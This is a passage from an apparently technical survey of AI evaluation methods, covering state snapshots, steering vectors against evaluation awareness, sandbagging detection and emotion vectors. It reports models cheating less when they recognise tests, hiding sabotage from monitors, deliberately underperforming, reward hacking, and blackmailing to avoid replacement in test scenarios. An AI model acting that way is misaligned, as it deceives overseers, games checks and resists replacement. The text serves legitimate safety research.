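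An evaluator should still test the chosen set-up. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) turned on the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, another serving program, and compared models' complete next-token scores bit for bit. Most set-ups passed every test on Llama-3.1-8B, but all four had mismatches in every kind of test on Gemma3-4B. On that model, vLLM's scores matched in none of the 90 comparisons that split the prompt into different pieces. The scores from Qin and colleagues' own program matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models.

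Moving a snapshot to different hardware adds another source of error. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that batch-invariant kernels still depend on the GPU's design. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) adds that two programs can each be deterministic and still produce different results for the same input.

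Rounding matters less for averages than for single runs. When Yuan and colleagues sampled four answers per problem at a temperature of 0.7, average accuracy on the 500-problem mathematics test varied across set-ups with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points in bfloat16. That is small compared with most steering effects in this field. But an evaluator who wants to know why a particular run went differently under steering needs deterministic software, because rounding alone could have caused the difference.

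### Reloading a cache or rebuilding it from the text

An evaluator can return to an earlier point by copying back a saved cache or by processing the text again. Copying restores the same bits. Reprocessing would produce the same cache in exact arithmetic, but rounding usually makes it differ, because the model generated its answer one token at a time and reprocessing normally handles many tokens at once.

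Qin and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B in vLLM's default mode and compared the scores it computed while writing an answer with those it computed when given the finished text. Only 53 of 384 pairs matched exactly. Scores computed with a reused cached prefix were identical to those computed from scratch in 3 of 14 cases. An evaluator who starts some branches from a reloaded cache and others from a rebuilt one therefore introduces a difference unrelated to the perturbation.

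The difference is not always tiny. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *AnchorKV* that dividing the same text into different pieces shifted token scores by up to 1.25. A shift of that size changes a token's odds against another by a factor of about 3.5, although the largest shift may affect a token the model would hardly ever choose.

Reloading a state is also much faster than rebuilding it from the text. For a text of 16,384 tokens, Su's system reloaded the state in 1.2 milliseconds, while processing the text again took 1,541 milliseconds. Reproducing the original rounding takes even longer if the model wrote much of the text, because the system then has to rebuild the state one token at a time. Zhang, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Making MoE-based LLM Inference Resilient with TARRAGON*, measured 0.58 milliseconds per layer for each generated token in a model with 32 layers. At that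 speed, replaying an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 19 seconds.

The price of reloading is storage. The size of a KV cache per token is

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number,

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head, and each number takes 2 bytes:

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KB.

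So a conversation of 4,096 tokens needs 512 MB. At 131,072 tokens, the cache takes 16 GB, about as much as the model's weights. The dose series described earlier used 200 prompts. If each had 1,000 tokens, the saved caches would take about 26 GB, and each cache would be the starting point for 65 answers.

Rebuilding with the hook off is still the right choice when no clean snapshot exists. But to save a steered state, the evaluator needs either the steered cache itself or the text and a record of the hook precise enough to repeat the steering at every token.

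### Systems that save and restore state

Ordinary servers scatter the caches of many conversations across GPU memory and use tables to find the pieces. Su's system is meant for one or a few conversations at a time and keeps the whole state in a fixed set of memory areas. A copy of these areas is called a capsule. The system offers four operations:

- Snapshot copies the live state into a capsule.
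- Restore copies a capsule back.
- Fork restores one capsule into several separate sessions.
- Rollback restores an earlier capsule of the same session.

In one test, Su forked a session and gave each branch a different continuation. Each branch produced the same tokens as a fresh run on the same text.

Models with a recurrent state process long prompts in chunks, and rounding makes the state depend slightly on where the chunks end. To restore the state exactly, the system saves at the last chunk boundary and processes the few remaining tokens again. Su compared the tokens at temperature zero but not their scores, so small differences in the probabilities could have gone unnoticed. The system also replays a recorded sequence of GPU operations, so a Python hook attached after the recording would not run. To steer the model, the evaluator has to include the added vector in the recording.

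DeltaBox saves an agent's sandbox, the isolated computer environment in which its tools run. The sandbox usually changes little from one step to the next. In coding tasks, a step changed about 12% of the program's memory on average and 0.005% of the files. DeltaBox therefore freezes the current layer of files and adds an empty layer on top for new changes, so it can go back just by switching layers. It also keeps frozen copies of running programs, from which it can quickly start new ones. To restore a sandbox, it switches the files and then resumes the program.

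DeltaBox saved a state in 10.83 milliseconds, while the agent was already waiting for the language model, and restored one in 1.86 milliseconds on average. E2B, an existing sandbox, took 1,072 milliseconds to save and 425 to restore. Docker, a common tool for packaging software, can save the files but not the running programs.

AnchorKV saves space by storing the residual stream at some layers and recomputing the keys and values from it. Whether this helps depends on the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the stream takes 8 KB per token at each layer, twice as much as that layer's keys and values, so saving it at every layer would double the storage. Saving it at every eighth layer takes 32 KB per token, a quarter of the full cache. The software restores the rest by rerunning the layers in between.

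Li and colleagues recovered every key and value exactly in models from six families. Exact recovery requires the same weights, number format, kernels and division into chunks as the original run. If a hook was active when the model computed the cache, it also has to be active at the same tokens in any layer the software reruns. Otherwise the rebuilt cache will mix steered and unsteered layers.

None of these systems saves everything in the table. DeltaBox deliberately leaves the agent's connection to the language model out of its snapshots, and a capsule holds the model's state but not the sandbox. To restore a steered agent, an evaluator has to save the model's state and the sandbox between the same two actions and reload them together.

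### Three standards of restoration

How exact a restoration has to be depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support.

| Standard | Definition | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Identical bits | The restored state and all scores computed from it match the reference exactly | Compare checksums, then process the same fixed texts and compare every score |
| Identical output probabilities | Every next token has the same probability, within a rounding tolerance fixed in advance | Process the same fixed texts and measure the KL divergence at each position, then compare it with the divergence between two undisturbed reloads |
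| Statistically indistinguishable behaviour | The rates of the behaviours under study differ by less than a stated margin | Sample many answers from restored and never-perturbed runs, and require the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference to lie within the margin |

Matching checksums verify only what the evaluator saved, so the procedure also compares scores from before saving and after reloading, with an unrelated conversation in between to overwrite the live state. The scores should come from fixed texts, because if the model writes its own, a single different token changes the rest of the answer and the comparison no longer measures the state at the start.

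Comparing written answers at temperature zero is simpler, but the answers can differ when the state was restored correctly and match when it wasn't. Zhang, Jing and colleagues report a fault-free run whose output diverged at token 30 because of batching, although checksums of the cache entries it used matched. In the experiment on deleted text described earlier, some models gave their usual answer from a stale cache.

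To illustrate the statistical standard, suppose a model endorses false claims in 20% of its answers and the evaluator accepts a difference of up to 5 percentage points. With 1,400 independent answers from each group, the confidence interval extends about 3 points on either side of the observed difference, so the restoration passes if that difference is below about 2 points. With 100 answers per group, the interval would extend 11 points each way, and even a perfect restoration would fail.

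This standard is enough for estimating the average effect of a dose, but it cannot rule out a leftover effect on an unmeasured behaviour. Claims about the cache, or about the cause of a single incident, require a bit-for-bit match.

### What cannot be reloaded or checked

A snapshot covers only the systems the evaluator controls. If an agent has sent an email, made a payment or published code, reloading its state does not undo the action. The restored agent may also repeat the action, because it has no record of it. If the evaluator forks the state into eight branches, each branch may send the same email. Gan, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Concordia* that even replaying a conversation is often impossible once tool calls have affected the outside world.

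Evaluators can avoid most of this by giving the agent simulated services whose state they can also save. If the agent needs a real service, evaluators can record its replies once and play them back in every branch that makes the same requests. A restored agent should also recheck anything that may have changed since its state was saved. Zhang, Jing and colleagues describe a coding agent whose file change was waiting for approval when another session updated the file. When the software released the approved change, it overwrote the newer version. Su warns that a robot's restored plan may no longer fit its surroundings, and recommends that the robot observe the scene again before it resumes.

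Outsiders usually cannot compare a closed model's weights or caches, see whether a hook is active, or find out which other requests shared the batch. Some services return probabilities for a few tokens, which allows a partial test of the second standard. Otherwise outsiders can use only the statistical standard, and even that is hard to apply. Zhao and colleagues cite gaps of up to 70% between the best and worst scores of hosted models on the same task, under settings that should have made every run identical. If a closed model behaves differently after a supposed restoration, an outsider cannot tell whether the cause is a leftover perturbation, an unannounced update or server load.

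## Testing for behaviour that a model hides during evaluation

With suitable controls and a clean state to return to, an evaluator can try to find out whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. The evaluator computes a vector that separates texts about testing from texts about ordinary use, subtracts it from the model's internal states during a safety evaluation, and checks whether the model behaves worse. If it does, the good behaviour may have depended on evaluation awareness, the model's internal recognition of the test.

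### Signs that conduct depends on the test

Adding one sentence to a prompt can reveal that a model behaves differently when it is told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports a test of two Anthropic models on a honeypot, a task built to tempt a model into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence had little effect on the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

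The comparison covers a single environment, and peralice calls it tentative. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across peralice's benchmark, a third of the next-lowest rate among the models. But it did cheat on an ordinary coding task with exploitable flaws, so part of its clean record on honeypots may come from recognising them.

A sentence in the prompt can easily strengthen a model's belief that it is being tested. Weakening that belief is harder, because a capable model may treat "this is not a test" as evidence of a test. Steering offers a way to weaken the belief without relying on a statement in the prompt.

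Evidence from other models is mixed. Donnelly and colleagues cite one experiment in which adding or removing remarks about testing in a model's written reasoning changed how often it acted covertly, and another in which such edits had at most small effects on the answers of open models. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* points out that a model may still recognise that it is being tested after the visible remarks are deleted. Small effects from editing the text are therefore weak evidence that this recognition doesn't affect behaviour.

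Reading a model's output is also an unreliable way to detect hidden behaviour. UK AISI examined cases where Anthropic's Mythos Preview continued sabotage it had already reasoned about. The model's reasoning did not match its visible actions in 65% of these cases, compared with 5% to 8% for two earlier models. The institute does not know why, and it lists evaluation awareness as an important limitation of its results.

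### What a change in misconduct can mean

If a model recognises the test in a share P of runs, its overall rate of misconduct is

P × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − P) × (rate when it does not).

Suppose the model recognises the test in 80% of runs, and misbehaves in 1% of those runs and 20% of the others. The evaluator sees misbehaviour in 4.8% of all runs. If steering lowers recognition to 30% and changes nothing else, the rate rises to 14.3%, and the increase reveals real misbehaviour that the model was hiding when it recognised the test.

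The vector may have other effects. If it also makes the model more cautious, so that misconduct in the unaware runs falls from 20% to 5%, the total becomes 3.8%. The evaluator would see a slight improvement and miss the hidden behaviour. Conversely, a vector that makes the model more willing to misbehave could raise misconduct to 14%, even if the model's behaviour never depended on whether it thought it was being tested.

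The evaluator needs to know how much the steering vector reduced the model's recognition that it was being evaluated, and whether the vector also changed the model's behaviour in some other way. Both are hard to measure when the model's real behaviour is unknown, so researchers have also tried the method on models in which they had planted a known behaviour.

### A model with a known answer

Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026) built such a model for *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR. They trained an open model with 49 billion parameters on invented documents that described it as using type hints in its Python code during evaluations but not in deployment. (Type hints are optional labels for the kind of data a function expects.) The documents also described a fictional company, Wood Labs, whose presence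 always meant that the model was being tested. In a second round of training, they reinforced the habit by having the model practise writing type hints in evaluation settings.

Hua, Qin and colleagues trained a model that wrote more type hints when the prompt contained signs of a test. They then steered its activations towards deployment, and it wrote code as if deployed even when the prompt contained the Wood Labs cue, which signalled a test.

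Type hints are useful here because they are harmless, so there is no obvious reason why a vector that merely weakened a model's refusals would remove them. Because the habit was planted, the evaluator also knows how the model writes in deployment and can check whether steering recovers that behaviour. With an ordinary model, the evaluator can see that behaviour changed but can't tell whether it moved towards the model's real conduct or towards something new.

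The vector came from the original model, before it had learned anything about type hints or Wood Labs. A vector from the trained model might only have represented type hints. Using the original model also matches how a developer might run an audit, by taking the vector from an early checkpoint and applying it to a later one that may have learned to behave differently during tests.

The main weakness is that the documents explicitly tied type hints to the general idea of evaluation, so a vector for that idea had a good chance of working. A model that picked up its habit during ordinary training might respond directly to certain cues and have no general representation of evaluation for the vector to suppress.

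In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams used models of the same type to separate what a model writes about testing from what it does. They resampled the models' reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of evaluation. The first model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in evaluation-like prompts, and a second, smaller model used them 65.3 points more often. If a steered model mentions evaluation less, that is therefore weak evidence that it no longer recognises evaluations.

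### How much of the behaviour steering removes

Donnelly and colleagues ran a harder trial on a version of Qwen3.5-27B that marks suspected tests with a section sign. Further training taught the model to stop discussing tests in its reasoning. It learned no single trigger, such as the name Wood Labs, so it has to infer from the prompt whether it is being tested. The steering vector again came from the model before this training. Donnelly and colleagues built it from the sixteen pairs of prompts that Hua, Qin and colleagues had used. One pair was "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:".

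The table gives the share of answers with the sign.

| Test material | No steering | Steered towards deployment | Told that it is not being evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 90.6% | 0.1% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 99.9% | 79.1% | 0.5% |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 63.2% | 37.9% | 0.9% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

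Steering almost removed the sign where it was already rare and left most of it where the model was nearly certain. The two results look more alike when measured in odds, which fell by a factor of about 35 on MMLU and more than 20 on HarmBench. Bigelow and colleagues' formula describes the same pattern, in which steering adds a fixed amount to the log odds whatever the starting point. A model that is 99.7% sure it is being tested therefore needs much stronger steering than one that is in doubt, and evaluators most want the method for suspicious models. The odds on BBH fell only by a factor of about three, which does not fit this pattern.

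Stronger steering soon harms the model's performance. Donnelly and colleagues added the vector at six layers and measured its length as a percentage of the typical activation length at each layer. On a set of general-knowledge questions, the sign appeared in 98% of answers without steering, 83% at a length of 8%, 69% at 10% and 47% at 12%. Up to 12%, accuracy barely changed, so steering could remove about half of the behaviour without much damage. At 14%, the sign still appeared in 30% of answers, and accuracy had fallen by 7.4 percentage points.

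Even this probably overstates how well the method would work in a real audit, because Donnelly and colleagues chose the layers and the dose based on how far the sign moved. An evaluator of an ordinary model has no such sign to guide those choices.

The plain statement in the last column did better than steering on every row. This may not hold for a model that has a reason to distrust its evaluators. The wording also mattered a great deal, since telling the model that it was deployed for a business customer left the MMLU rate at 98.3%. Still, a plain statement takes almost no effort to try, so any comparison should include one.

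In their model, the sign tended to appear on prompts with exam-like features, and was slightly less common on prompts where the original model had voiced suspicion about the user's motives. It almost never appeared in simulated office scenarios where an agent can commit blackmail, even when the prompt announced an evaluation. The results therefore provide little evidence about steering's effect in those scenarios, which developers often use.

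Donnelly and colleagues also used the model to test whether evaluators can detect unspoken recognition. They scored each detection method by the chance that it ranks a random answer with the sign above a random answer without it, so guessing scores 0.5. They read the activations just before the model began to reason. The best probe had a median score of 0.66 over four sets of prompts, and the best method of any kind reached 0.72. The vector that steered best scored only 0.49 as a detector. An evaluator who subtracts this vector has no reliable way to check that the recognition is gone.

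### Anthropic's experiments

Anthropic has applied this kind of steering to its own models before release. It did so with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in autumn 2025, after finding that features related to evaluation had become more active during training. According to Hua, the steering vectors came from sparse-autoencoder features, including one labelled "AI safety", and from contrasting prompts that introduced a scenario as fictional or real. Suppressing these representations made the model speak less often of being tested. It also made misaligned responses more common, but Anthropic considered the increase moderate because the steered model usually misbehaved no more often than its unsteered predecessors.

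The choice of features makes the results harder to interpret. Anthropic picked features that had become more prominent during training, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, but that training was also meant to make the model behave well. A feature labelled "AI safety" might represent suspicion of a safety test, concern for safety, or both. Suppressing concern for safety could worsen the model's behaviour even if it had never suspected a test.

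*Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the result of a later experiment, apparently on Claude Opus 4.6, that included random vectors as controls. Under one vector, the model misbehaved more often than unsteered Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but less often than unsteered Sonnet 4.5. The other vectors and the random controls had much smaller effects.

Comparing a steered model with unsteered ones is somewhat reassuring, because it gives a rough upper limit on how badly the steered model behaved. It does not rank the models fairly, because the unsteered models may also have recognised the test, and steering might have raised their rates of bad conduct too. A fair ranking would require steering all the models at matched strengths.

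Ivanov also quotes an experiment on blackmail in which Anthropic subtracted a vector for "testing" as opposed to "conversation" at a strength of 0.1. Anthropic estimated unspoken awareness with an activation oracle, a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations, and the estimates were very high without steering. Donnelly and colleagues tested both tools on their own model. The best oracle reading scored 0.63 as a detector. In a first search over settings, a vector from Anthropic's pair of sentences reduced the share of answers with the section sign from 98% to 84%. This was the weakest result of the five vectors they tried, but even the best vector only reduced the share to 76%. Other models may respond differently, but an evaluator cannot assume that a plausible contrast will remove most of the recognition.

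The newer figures concern how common evaluation awareness is. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, investigators with interpretability tools examined transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings tied awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports the shares of transcripts that reached this level:

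| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. The objection is fair. A judge who links an internal reading to a choice is offering an interpretation, and the link might disappear if someone suppressed the representation. Nor does the score tell whether the choice was a better one or a worse one than the model would have made in ordinary use.

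In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. It kept the rating at "low" for Opus 5.5 in September 2026.

### The bookshelf vector

In spring 2026, UK AISI's Model Transparency Team repeated Anthropic's approach on GLM-5, an open model, after finding signs that the model behaved differently when tested. The team used a well-known blackmail scenario, in which a model working as an office agent is going to be replaced and has the means to prevent it. The team added each vector at all layers at once, as Anthropic had, and tested the model on mathematics and tool use to check that it still worked.

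Some of the UK AISI team's control vectors came from pairs of sentences unrelated to safety or testing, such as "She placed the book on the bottom shelf" and "She placed the book on the top shelf". The vector from this pair changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector contrasting evaluation with deployment did, according to Smith in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated summary of the team's post. GLM-5 typically committed blackmail when steered towards the bottom shelf, but when steered towards the top shelf it often said that it was in an evaluation, and did not commit blackmail.

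The effect of a vector could also reverse as the dose grew. A single vector could make GLM-5 mention evaluation less often and make it less likely to misbehave in the runs where it didn't mention evaluation. The vector may have made the model more cautious, which would hide the effect of lost recognition, as in the earlier example. Steering also changes which runs contain no mention of evaluation, so those runs may not be comparable before and after steering.

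The team believes Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real changes in behaviour under test, and it did not conclude that the method had failed. But it thinks more work is needed before anyone can be confident, and that safety claims based on steering call for caution.

The bookshelf result is compatible with the view that recognising the test restrains the model, because the vector moved stated awareness of being tested and blackmail in opposite directions. The vector may have happened to overlap with GLM-5's representation of evaluation. It came from a single pair of sentences, so there was no averaging to cancel accidental differences between them, and applying it at every layer gave those differences many chances to affect behaviour. However, the result rules out the simpler inference that misconduct rose because the vector was about evaluation, since a vector about shelves had the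 same effect.

The SteerCheck audit also casts doubt on the random controls used for Opus 4.6. Random directions mostly miss the dimensions along which a model's activations naturally vary, whereas any vector computed from text tends to lie in them. In the audit, random vectors confined to the eight main dimensions had considerably larger effects than unrestricted ones. It is therefore easier for a vector to have a larger effect than random vectors than to have a larger effect than vectors computed from unrelated sentences.

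The baseline should include many more unrelated vectors. Smith suggests that laboratories should instead rely on them less, because they are not neutral. An evaluator could build a hundred vectors from unrelated sentence pairs, scale them to the same off-target KL, and see where the evaluation vector ranks. If none of them raises blackmail as much as the evaluation vector does, that vector's meaning probably matters, but if twenty do, the result is unremarkable. The evaluator should also record spoken awareness for each unrelated vector, since one that lowers it is not a clean control.

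### Changing what the model thinks the test is for

The UK team also tried vectors that change the test's apparent purpose, for instance from safety to capability, without changing the model's belief that it is being tested. Early results suggested that these worked at least as well as suppressing the model's awareness of the test. They may also conflict less with the scenario, which often looks like a test.

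*Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* similarly built a steering vector from 270 pairs of prompts that differed in whether a human or an automated system would evaluate the answer. In scenarios about murder and corporate espionage, steering towards the automated grader made the model more misaligned, and steering towards the human made it less so. In the blackmail scenario, steering towards the automated grader slightly improved alignment, and steering towards the human had no effect.

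One explanation is that the model behaves better when it expects a person to look. A reader of the post suggested another, that training may have linked the word "human" with honest and cooperative conduct, so subtracting the vector for that word removes some of that conduct. Another commenter replicated the result after separating the identity of the grader from the criterion for grading. A vector for "human" built from sentences that do not mention grading would be a good test of the second explanation.

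The direction of such effects also varies across models. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) steered open reasoning models towards and away from awareness of a test, and found that greater awareness increased compliance with harmful requests in some models and decreased it in others. A model might comply more when it thinks it is being tested because it assumes the request is a harmless exercise.

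Evaluators can also make a test harder to recognise. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveyed open models on scenarios of this type and found that most of them almost never voiced awareness of being tested. This awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the surrounding scenario was. Removing instructions that told a model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated the awareness even in capable models. Where such changes are enough, evaluators can avoid the side effects of steering.

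### Noise as a test for deliberate underperformance

A model may also hide ability by deliberately underperforming on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (December 2024), Tice, Kreer and colleagues proposed detecting it by adding random noise to a model's weights. A model that is doing its best should get worse as the noise grows, but one that is sandbagging may improve if the noise disrupts whatever makes it underperform before it damages the underlying skill. The team observed such improvements in models they had instructed or trained to underperform, and presented the pattern as a general sign of sandbagging.

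The method doesn't require evaluators to guess which concept to suppress, which is a considerable advantage given the problems with evaluation vectors. But its results must be compared with chance. Suppose a model knows the answers to a four-option multiple-choice test but deliberately picks wrong ones and scores 5%. Noise that made its choices completely random would raise the score to 25% without recovering any knowledge. That rise would show that the low score was not due to ordinary ignorance, but only a score well above 25% would show what the model can do.

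A model can also underperform by convincingly imitating a weaker model, which is harder to detect. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested detection methods against this kind of sandbagging in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team trained five models, some of which held back under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify those models using prompts, internal measurements and further training. The second team could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the honest ones. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the hidden performance, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back.

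This weakens the case for using noise alone to detect hidden behaviour. If a model's score rises under noise, that is a reason to investigate, but a fall is poor evidence that the model isn't holding back, since the mechanism it uses to hold back may be as robust to noise as the skill it hides.

### Honesty steering and AuditBench

An evaluator can also steer a model towards honesty and ask about its behaviour, instead of suppressing its recognition that it is being tested. *AuditBench* (2026) offers a way to measure how well this works. It contains 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI agent questions a model over several turns using a given set of tools, then names the behaviour it suspects. Evaluators already know the hidden behaviour, so they can measure how much each tool helps the agent identify it.

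The rate of discovery was about 0.35 to 0.39 with the original honesty-steering tool and 0.83 to 0.91 with a tool from April 2026. This large gap between two versions of the same idea is a reason to be cautious about negative results. An auditor who had only the first tool and found nothing would have had little reason to clear the model.

Results also depend on the agent that investigates the model. In the original experiments, agents succeeded most often with tools that only prompted the model, and *AuditBench* describes a gap between tools and agents, in which a tool could produce accurate hypotheses that the agent then failed to use. A low discovery rate can therefore mean that steering drew out nothing useful, or that the steered model made an admission which the agent overlooked.

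Honesty steering risks producing false confessions. A vector that makes a model more likely to agree with accusations would help evaluators discover more hidden behaviour, but it would also produce admissions from models that have no such behaviour. Evaluators can measure this effect by asking models without a planted behaviour the same questions at the same steering strength. They can also treat an admission as a lead and look for the behaviour itself with steering turned off.

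## Changing emotion-like states and measuring conduct

A model under pressure may behave worse than one doing routine work. Evaluators can test this by adding a vector for an emotion, such as desperation, to the model's activations and counting how often it blackmails someone or cheats. "Emotion" here means a direction in those activations derived from texts about that emotion. Whether the model feels anything is a separate question that matters more for the ethics of these experiments than for their results.

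### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, built vectors for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character with that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. They averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be clear. To get each emotion's vector, they took the average for its stories, subtracted the average across all the emotions, and then removed the main dimensions along which activations vary on neutral text.

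Steering strength is expressed as a fraction of the average activation length, and the tests of conduct used values from −0.1 to 0.1. In the blackmail test, a version of the office scenario described earlier, the model learns from company email that the executive in charge of replacing it is having an affair. In the coding test, the model has to write a program that adds up a list of numbers faster than is possible without cheating. The numbers in the test lists are evenly spaced, so a shortcut formula passes the tests but gives wrong sums for other lists. Such cheating is called reward hacking. The table gives the results for one blackmail scenario and this coding task.

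| Steering, at strength 0.05 | Blackmail | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

On seven impossible coding tasks, raising the strength of the "desperate" vector from −0.1 to 0.1 increased reward hacking from about 5% to about 70%. Raising the "calm" vector over the same range reduced it from about 65% to about 10%. These results are probably not independent, because the "calm" vector lowers the scores of words such as "desperate", so subtracting it partly amounts to adding desperation. The blackmail figures also come from an early snapshot of the model. The released version rarely blackmails anyone, according to Anthropic's summary of the research, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026).

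Counting only blackmail would have made the model's conduct appear to improve under stronger "angry" steering when it was getting worse. Blackmail peaked at a strength of about 0.025 and then declined. At 0.1, the model told the whole company about the affair, which gave away its leverage. Strong steering away from "calm" often had the same result.

An evaluator also cannot assume that pleasant emotions make a model safer. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, and subtracting "nervous" increased it, apparently because the model had fewer moral reservations. Adding the "calm" vector almost eliminated cheating, but it also made the model more sycophantic, as did adding "happy" or "loving". Subtracting these vectors made the model harsher. When a user believed that their paintings predicted the future, the model politely disagreed without steering. With "loving" at 0.1, it called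 the paintings a gift, and with "calm" at −0.1, it told the user to see a psychiatrist immediately.

The model's written reasoning did not always show the effect. When Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted "calm", the model cheated and had outbursts in capital letters. When they added "desperate", it cheated just as much, but its reasoning in the sum-of-a-list task stayed composed. A monitor that flags agitated language would have caught only the first case.

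General disruption is an unlikely explanation because different emotions had different effects. But these differences do not rule out the problem of the bookshelf vector, so a repeat of the experiment should include vectors from stories unrelated to emotion.

### Varying a dose in the prompt

The same paper includes another experiment with doses, which involves no perturbation. In the prompt, a user writes that they have taken Tylenol, a painkiller, and feel great. Sofroniew and colleagues changed only the dose, from a safe 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg, and measured how active the emotion vectors were. In the model's early layers, their activity was similar for both prompts. In the later layers, where the model had combined the number with its context, the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose.

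This shows that the vectors respond to the meaning of a text and not only to emotional words, but it doesn't show that they affect what the model does. The milligrams also don't measure steering strength. A small experiment compared activation with behavior in the absence of steering. The researchers ran six versions of the blackmail prompt 50 times each. The versions that led to more blackmail tended to have higher "desperate" and lower "calm" activation before the model had written anything. That agrees with the steering results, although six prompts can differ in many other ways.

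### Extension to open models

*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, October 2026) extended the story method to 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception, in six open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. For each pair, other models wrote 2,000 stories in five languages and ten genres. Each story was matched with one that has the same setting but shows the other side of the pair, so the difference of means should contain less irrelevant information. The two million stories cost about $500 in total.

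They also tested how the number of stories used to build a vector affects it. With eight stories per side, a vector could be used to tell new stories apart fairly well, but two vectors built from separate sets of eight had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 per side the similarity was above 0.9, and with 500 it was above 0.99. A vector that works as a detector may therefore be a poor choice for steering, because another sample of stories would have given a different direction.

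The steering tests used neutral prompts and scored the answers from 0 to 2, much as *AXBENCH* does. At the best layer and strength, the three instruction-tuned models averaged 1.18 to 1.27. In one example, steering away from honesty about limits made Qwen3-8B call itself "the ultimate genius". These tests show that the vectors change what a model writes about a theme. Scherbakov and colleagues also reduced harmful answers by steering models under jailbreak attack. They did not repeat the blackmail measurements, so the evidence for that result still comes only from Claude.

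### The conflict in the Mythos Preview system card

Anthropic applied emotion vectors to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and reported the results in its system card of April 2026. Peiris (2026) points out in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that two of the findings seem to conflict, because negative emotion looks protective in one and dangerous in the other. When the model could take destructive actions, steering it towards positive emotions made such actions more common, and steering it towards negative emotions made them rarer. When the model kept failing at a task, activation along the "desperate" vector rose before it cheated and dropped once it had found a shortcut.

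Peiris compares the published results with two hypotheses and proposes tests to decide between them, but ran no experiment. On the first hypothesis, the vectors represent states that work like emotions and cause the behaviour. On the second, the model represents its situation, such as having few options left or being monitored, and the emotion vectors pick up part of that representation only because people describe such situations in emotional language.

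Peiris thinks two observations favour the second hypothesis. First, a vector for perfectionism, a character trait, reduced destructive actions much as a vector for paranoia did, so both may have made the model treat the situation as calling for care. Second, in one failed attempt at a proof, the "satisfied" vector became more active as the model presented a wrong answer. The second observation is weak evidence, since people are also satisfied with wrong proofs when they believe them.

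The two findings conflict only if all negative emotions are treated alike, but "desperate" and "sad" had opposite effects on blackmail in the experiments on Sonnet 4.5. The finding about destructive actions comes from steering, whereas the one about cheating comes from reading activations, which cannot show that desperation caused the cheating.

Peiris's main proposal is to measure the emotion vectors during episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed what it had done. The card analyses those episodes with sparse-autoencoder features, some of them related to concealment and avoiding suspicion. If the emotion vectors stayed flat while these features were active, a monitor based on emotions would miss the behaviour. This finding would not, however, establish what causes cheating after repeated failure. To test that, an evaluator would have to change the representation of the situation while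 holding the emotion vectors constant, and then do the reverse.

### A direction for pain

In *The Pain Axis* (2026), Valen Tagliabue, Leonard Dung and Cameron Berg looked for a direction specific to pain, as distinct from fear or unhappiness in general. They wrote 200 sentences. Half describe physical, psychological, social, moral or cognitive pain. The other half are controls, which describe fear, other negative emotions, bad events, painless bodily sensations or neutral facts. To get the pain vector, they subtracted the mean for the controls from the mean for the pain sentences and removed the main dimensions along which the controls varied.

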